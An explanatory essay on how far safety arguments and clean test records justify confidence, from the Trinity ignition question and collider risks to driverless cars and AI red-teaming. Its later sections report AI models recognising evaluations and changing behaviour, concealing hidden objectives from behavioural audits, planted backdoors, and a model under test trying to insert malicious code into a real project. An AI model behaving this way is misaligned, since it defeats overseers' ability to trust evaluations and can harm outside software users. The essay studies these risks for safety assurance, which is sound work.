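Pessimistic assumptions protect against a wrong number, but not against a process that nobody has included. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the report left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Even if the oceans had 20 times as much deuterium,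 a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the risk at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. Under the formula, a limit of one in three million is demanding. If the calculation had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below one in 3,000 to meet that limit.

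In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) praises the physicists for taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the physicists badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He suggests the project could have asked one group to make the strongest case against testing and another to analyse the problem separately.

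### Castle Bravo

Ord also argues that a later mistake at Los Alamos should reduce our confidence in the ignition calculation. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006), its designers predicted 6 megatons, but it released 15. The usual explanation, which Ord repeats, is that the designers had assumed one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute no energy, but it supplied much of it.

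That explanation is probably wrong. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that in modern simulations at Los Alamos, lithium-7 adds little to the explosion. Livermore got similar results with its own programs. The explanation was plausible because physicists at the time did greatly underestimate how often lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel. Their estimate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other error, perhaps in how the designers described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

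The Castle Bravo test harmed people mainly because planners were wrong about where the fallout would land, not because the yield was larger than predicted. Fallout reached inhabited atolls, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that the atolls would have been contaminated at the predicted yield too, because planners had not adequately considered fallout from the highest part of the cloud. The planners had allowed for a larger explosion than expected, and the book cites a message sent before the test in which the designers gave about 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning. But scientists had estimated the fallout by scaling up measurements from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, which put the atolls well outside the dangerous area. Planners had little confidence in this method.

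Bravo supports the warning that experts can make serious mistakes even when lives are at stake, but it is weaker evidence against the ignition argument. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, while the ignition report set a limit using assumptions biased towards danger. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6, but made little difference to the amount of plutonium, which fell short by a factor of more than 100,000.

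### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders raised similar fears. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began running in New York State in 2000, critics worried that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The official *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" these disasters. It also used evidence that did not come from theory alone. The Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

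*Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives figures for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), run by the European laboratory CERN:

| Where | Period | Collisions at LHC energies or above |
|---|---|---|
| LHC | 10 years | 10¹⁷ |
| Earth | 4 billion years | 6 × 10²² |
| Sun | 4 billion years | 7 × 10²⁶ |

The Earth has survived about 600,000 times as many of these collisions as the LHC would produce in a decade, assuming that cosmic rays are single protons. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) notes that if they were heavier nuclei, a similar estimate would shrink roughly in proportion to their mass. For iron, dividing by 56 would still leave more than 10,000 times as many.

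This comes close to observing a fair sample of the dangerous events, but a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies on at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the Earth. In a collider, however, beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to remain on Earth.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) dealt with this problem for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. Astronomers would then see more exploding stars than they do. The three physicists used this to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000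 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Dar and his co-authors also admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to escape their conclusion.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however few planets do. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to happen, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

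For black holes at the LHC, CERN first relied mainly on theory. Stephen Hawking had predicted that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed this. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how CERN's 2008 safety report moved away from the theoretical arguments of its 2003 report and relied on cosmic rays, following work by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Their argument has three layers:

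1. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays create, and both have survived.
3. If they were stable and also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, long before now. Astronomers can see old white dwarfs, so fast-growing black holes of this kind don't exist.

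The white dwarfs also avoid most of the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because people on Earth would still be here to notice if those stars had disappeared. But the third layer still needs theory to calculate how a black hole would slow down and grow inside a star, and *The Black Hole Case* points out that this layer ultimately depended on eight particular white dwarfs. The CERN committee that reviewed the safety report called it "proof", which is too strong for an argument of this kind.

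*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can only be P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is anywhere near one in a thousand, it makes no practical difference whether P(X | A) is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻¹⁵.

### How likely disaster is if the argument fails

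The weakest part of the analysis is P(X | not A), the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. No one can estimate it from past cases, because nobody has ever observed the destruction of a planet by an experiment. Yet the answer depends heavily on it. For an argument that gives one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
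|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues apply this to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overconfident to assume a figure that low without further argument, and conclude that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

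This seems too pessimistic, because a flawed argument often has a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the case for RHIC, but their corrected version gave a lower upper bound on the risk than Dar and his co-authors had calculated. The ignition report left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests later produced large amounts of this carbon, but the reaction couldn't set the air on fire. Ord and colleagues seem to have been wrong about why Bravo was so powerful, but their general argument still holds. Most flaws don't make a disaster likely, so an error rate that counts every serious flaw should be paired with a fairly low P(X | not A). A higher value is reasonable only if "flawed" means that the main reason for expecting safety has failed.

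The LHC's years of operation without a catastrophe hardly help to settle the disagreement, because survival was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

### Whether the analysis would forbid everything

Critics worried that the analysis would prohibit every action, since no one can prove beyond all possible error that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

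That works for pencils but not for colliders, because physicists could describe a possible mechanism and switching the machine off carried no similar danger. In such cases people have to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and the downsides of waiting for a better argument. Delaying the Trinity test also carried risks, because the project's scientists had begun the work fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

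The same reasoning applies to doubts about the analysis itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the analysis is wrong and people should accept a report's risk estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to worrying about AI, that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify banning almost anything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If an expert puts the risk at 5%, allowing for a small chance that her reasoning is wrong barely changes the estimate. It would matter much more if a developer claimed to have shown that the risk was one in a billion.

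### When a second argument helps

A second argument can reduce the chance that everything supporting a conclusion is flawed. For arguments A₁ and A₂,

P(both flawed) = P(A₁ flawed) × P(A₂ flawed | A₁ flawed)

Suppose two safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a flaw in the first raises the chance of a flaw in the second to 10%, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The benefit of adding a second argument therefore depends more on whether it could fail for the same reason as the first than on how good it is.

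The arguments for RHIC's safety were partly independent in this way. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the cosmic-ray evidence could be misleading, but noted that these problems did not affect the separate theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist or that RHIC couldn't make them. The first and third layers of the LHC argument are also fairly independent, because old white dwarfs would be evidence of safety even if Hawking was wrong about evaporation.

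Arguments that look different can share a hidden weakness. The comparisons between cosmic rays and the LHC all assume special relativity, though physicists have tested it very thoroughly. Arguments from the survival of the Earth all share the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed, whatever kinds of disaster they cover. Arguments can also share contributors. Mangano, who worked at CERN, helped write both the main black hole study and the safety report that relied on it. An assumption that seemed obvious to him could have gone unquestioned in both, though his involvement doesn't make either one wrong.

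Repeating a calculation mostly protects against mistakes in the calculation. When Livermore repeated the Los Alamos simulations of Bravo with different programs, a programming mistake became a much less likely explanation for the result. But if both laboratories used the same faulty measurements of lithium, their programs could give the same wrong answer.

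## How much testing alone can establish

Statisticians can calculate how much trust a record of 3,000 runs without a failure supports, and for rare failures it is surprisingly little. Such a record is still appealing because two safety arguments can share a mistake that nobody has noticed, and the record doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of how the system works.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If testers run it n times, and the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use, the chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

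(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

So 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses has passed with a severity of 0.95, because if it were false, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The same record is almost worthless as evidence that the system fails less than once in a million uses, because a system with ten times that failure rate would still have a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

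### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers often quote a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. If a system on each of 1,000 aircraft only just met the target, the fleet would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life, and an airliner has many critical systems. The official requirement left out software faults, but they saw no good reason to exempt software.

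By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target, which would take a single copy roughly 340,000 years.

Running many copies at once shortens testing, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

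Testers can sometimes save time by running a program faster than it runs in real use. If a program normally receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the testing would take only 1.3 years. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing it this way would save almost no time.

Testers could also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. To reach the target, testers would have to keep removing ever rarer bugs, and the last one alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

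Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, in the hope that the teams won't all make the same mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so versions written by different teams can still fail on the same ones.

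Littlewood and Strigini reached their own conclusion with Bayes' theorem. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this person would expect an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. To expect an even chance of a billion more, they would first have to see a billion hours without a failure.

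Software this reliable may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. But people knew this only because they had watched very many switches in use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

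### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate this low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time of the paper, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could collect enough evidence by test-driving before releasing its cars to the public.

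Google's project became the company Waymo, which released its cars first and collected the miles afterwards. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had added 50 million of those miles in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so at that pace they would have passed 275 million about a week later. Waymo's figures imply the following totals:

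| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | about 440 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the human drivers in this comparison, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a billion billion. Luck can't explain the result, so the miles are a severe test of the claim that these cars have fewer serious crashes. The remaining doubt is whether the comparison is fair.

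The figures for human drivers come from police reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes how Waymo's analysts match them to the kind of vehicles Waymo uses and the roads and places where it operates. The analysts also raise the number of human injury crashes to account for unreported ones.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers run, made their own comparison with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that they found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven too little for a reliable estimate. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*,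 adds that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers.

The miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, with about a 20% chance of one or none. The figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. A tucson.com article, *Data*, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one counts even if the Waymo car was not to blame. With one death, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so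 Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet the same standard. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The miles also don't show that the cars are safe on freeways, because Waymo leaves freeway driving out of the comparison. In May 2026 it suspended freeway rides to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

The cars also keep changing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that any software update or change in road conditions could invalidate earlier experience. Anyone who counts all 271 million miles in favour of the current software assumes that no update has made it worse. That may well be true, but the case for it depends partly on theory.

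Waymo reached the mileage that the calculation called for by carrying passengers, so it had to decide that the cars were safe enough long before it had this evidence. The company describes the mileage data as retrospective and says it judges readiness by a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Combining a theoretical argument with clean tests

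A good theoretical argument can greatly reduce the amount of testing that people need. Suppose engineers have reason to be 90% sure that a program has no faults, and that if it does have one, it fails once in 1,000 runs. A faulty program would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the program is fault-free is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%

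The result depends on both assumptions:

| Initial probability of no faults | Failure rate if faulty | Probability of no faults after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 73% |
| 90% | 1 in a million | 90.01% |

The tests in the bottom row are nearly useless for finding out whether the program has a fault, but a fault that causes failures so rarely also does less harm. An engineer who starts 90% sure that the program has no fault and sees 1,000 clean runs should put the chance of failure on the next run at no more than about 1 in 25,000, whatever failure rate we assume for a faulty program. Someone with no prior opinion would put it at about 1 in 1,000.

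The difference is even larger over long periods, because a fault-free program never fails. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a person with no prior opinion puts the chance of another million such hours at only 0.1%, while the engineer puts it at 90% or more.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby applied this idea to pairs of systems in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Imagine a nuclear reactor with two shutdown systems. System A is complicated, and engineers have tested it heavily. System B is so simple that it may have no faults at all, and perhaps someone has proved it correct. Both can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

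P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails at most once in 10,000 emergencies and engineers are 99.9% sure that B is perfect, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 10 million. To establish that by testing alone, they would need about 30 million simulated emergencies without a failure.

Engineers usually can't multiply the failure rates of two programs to find how often both will fail, because the same difficult input may make both fail. But whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the input, so an input that is hard for A doesn't make B less likely to be perfect.

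Multiplying can still understate the risk if the doubts about A and B have a common source. Suppose both come from a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If they did, A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise both are flawless. A's average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, and B's overall chance of being imperfect is still 0.1%, but the risk that both fail is up to one in a million, ten times the one in 10 million that multiplying gives.

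A figure like 99.9% is also hard to justify. Nobody can observe that a program is perfect, so there are no statistics on how many programs like B are perfect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced only successes. For someone who starts with no opinion, the probability of another success after n successes out of n is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product will fall short, and justifying 99.9% would take almost 1,000 successes.

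A proof can be a better reason for confidence. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. That now looks too pessimistic for programs like the verified stages of CompCert, in which years of random testing found no errors. But the engineers still have to allow for mistakes in the argument, including its specification and trusted base. To be 99.9% sure, they would have to think such mistakes ruin fewer than one in 1,000 proofs of this kind.

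### What a clean red-team result proves

The rule of three assumes that the tests are representative and independent, that the system stays the same, and that testing doesn't affect its behaviour. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI models. Developers often replace a model within months, and may change its instructions or the tools it can use before then, so Koopman's warning about updates applies to AI models in general.

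In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to do something harmful, such as explain how to make a weapon. They often use a fixed set of prompts, and one well-known set, AdvBench, has 520. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model which gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give them to up to 0.57% of such requests, or 5,700 in every million. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts:

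| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result with 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring this chance down to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | about 300,000 |

Kaur doesn't conclude that these tests are worthless. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean answers multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same 520 answers multiply the odds by only about 1.3. So existing tests can be good evidence about common harms but not about rare catastrophic ones.

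These calculations treat each prompt as an independent test, but many prompts are variations on the same few templates. If the prompts come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

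Test prompts may also differ from those that users write. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled what people had asked. But most of those people weren't trying to cause harm, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The test prompts may be quite similar to real attacks, but no large public collection of attacks exists to compare them with.

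Skilled attackers who adapt to the model's answers can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, because the team fails against 90% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 fixed prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. But if the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure raises the odds by only half. A developer therefore has to measure how often the team succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and how often it gets a false alarm from a safe one. Kaur says that developers almost never report the first figure. Developers can also easily overcount their tests, since an expert who tries 100 prompts in a row, adjusting each in response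 to the last, has run one test rather than 100.

Similar problems affect tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the stealth and awareness of its situation it would need to cause serious harm. The paper reports that the model's results on simplified tasks gave only weak support for the broader claims about real use.

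Tests can also endanger outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found this in July 2026, when a model under evaluation tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though it did no damage.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a bridge, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Developers can also monitor their models in use, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, judging by AISI's pre-release tests.

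If a model can recognise tests, most of a clean record could be irrelevant in the worst case. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 tests then provide evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even this bound assumes that those 300 tests are representative of real use.

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the effect on behaviour is what matters and that Anthropic has said too little about it. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 in behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that the company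 gave almost no indication of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look safer or more dangerous.

If a model can recognise tests and adjusts its behaviour to pass them, more tests may not help. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one behaves exactly like a model without one during testing. By Bayes' theorem, if both models are certain to pass, even a million clean tests leave the probability of a hidden objective unchanged.

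Testing can't expose a model that hides its objective perfectly, but a real model might make mistakes. If a model revealed a hidden objective in one of every 1,000 tests on average, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. However, nobody knows how often such a model would make a mistake, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of tests.

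Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as those about demographic bias. For hidden objectives, they want auditors to look inside the model as well. One method uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside auditors usually lack the access needed to use probes. A probe that detects deception in researchers' examples might also miss it in a new model with a different hidden objective, so Seth and Sankarapu don't think these methods are mature enough to establish on their own what behavioural tests can't.

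## Theoretical safety guarantees proposed for AI

Behavioural tests can't expose a perfectly hidden objective or cover situations that don't exist yet, and some failures may be irreversible. An argument that covers all cases could fill these gaps, just as a proof about a program covers every input.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI needs guarantees of this kind. It notes that months of testing before ChatGPT's release did not stop users from getting round its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that testers would have almost no hope of finding without knowing the trigger. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the paper credits deeper theory with cutting the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers tested that theory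 by breaking beams, and better steel and inspections presumably helped too.

### Certified robustness

Researchers have proved guarantees for one narrow property of image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Many defences worked only until someone invented a stronger attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's label.

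Their method works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

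The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × [1.28 − (−1.28)] ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the worst classifier that gives the top label to 90% of the noisy copies. This classifier divides the space of possible pictures with a flat boundary 0.64 away from the original. As an attacker moves the picture straight towards the boundary, the share of noisy copies with that label falls from 90% and reaches 50% only at the boundary. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about how the network works.

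Calculating the radius requires p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it by running the network on a sample of noisy copies. If 90 out of 100 get the top label, the testers can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least about 0.84, which reduces the radius to about 0.5. Larger samples increase the radius slowly. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 0.997 for p_A and a radius of about 1.4. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is only about 2.

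So even this guarantee rests partly on observation. The observations are unusually good evidence because testers generate the noise themselves and therefore know that their sample is representative, whereas nobody knows whether the prompts in a red-team test are.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels:

| Radius | Correct label, guaranteed within this radius | Correct label with no attack |
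|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A change of 0.64 could alter one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would alter each value by less than half a level. Turning the picture by a few degrees usually makes a far larger change. The theorem also guarantees only that the label won't change, whether or not it is correct.

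In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the guaranteed accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by first cleaning up the noisy copies with an image-generating model. This was a large improvement, but the kind of guarantee was the same. This kind of guarantee doesn't transfer easily to language models, because a small change such as adding the word "not" should often change the answer.

Other researchers want to certify neural networks that control machines. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan for a British research programme on guarantees for AI, programme director Nora Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests training a second network to supply a certificate that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind is a quantity that is zero when the grid is in its ideal state, and positive and falling otherwise.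 For example, if a controller halves every deviation x each second, x² falls to a quarter of its value each second, so the grid must settle towards its ideal state. Unlike the theorem about noisy pictures, such a certificate depends on a correct description of how the grid responds.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part framework for safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

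Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and its brakes respond after 0.1 seconds. According to the world model, they then slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. It will stop within

2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.2 metres

If a specification requires that a robot never hit a shelf, a verifier can prove that a controller which always brakes at least 1.2 metres away meets it. The proof covers every route and arrangement of shelves, but only observation can establish how well the brakes work. On a wet floor that halves their effect, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the shelf. The specification is also incomplete, because it has no requirement about people.

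Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objected to the framework in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather researchers analysed particular threats directly. He also thinks that networks with billions of adjustable numbers are far too large for verification tools. Computers round these numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the real network.

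Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection using the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but they had no proof that it would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the world models needed for the worst threats. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating it in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

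Supporters reply that a useful world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. It can also include things that couldn't. For example, the claim that brakes slow a vehicle by at least 2 metres per second every second is true whether they achieve 2, 3 or 4. Supporters also propose narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the body. A monitor can also compare the world model with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two don't match.

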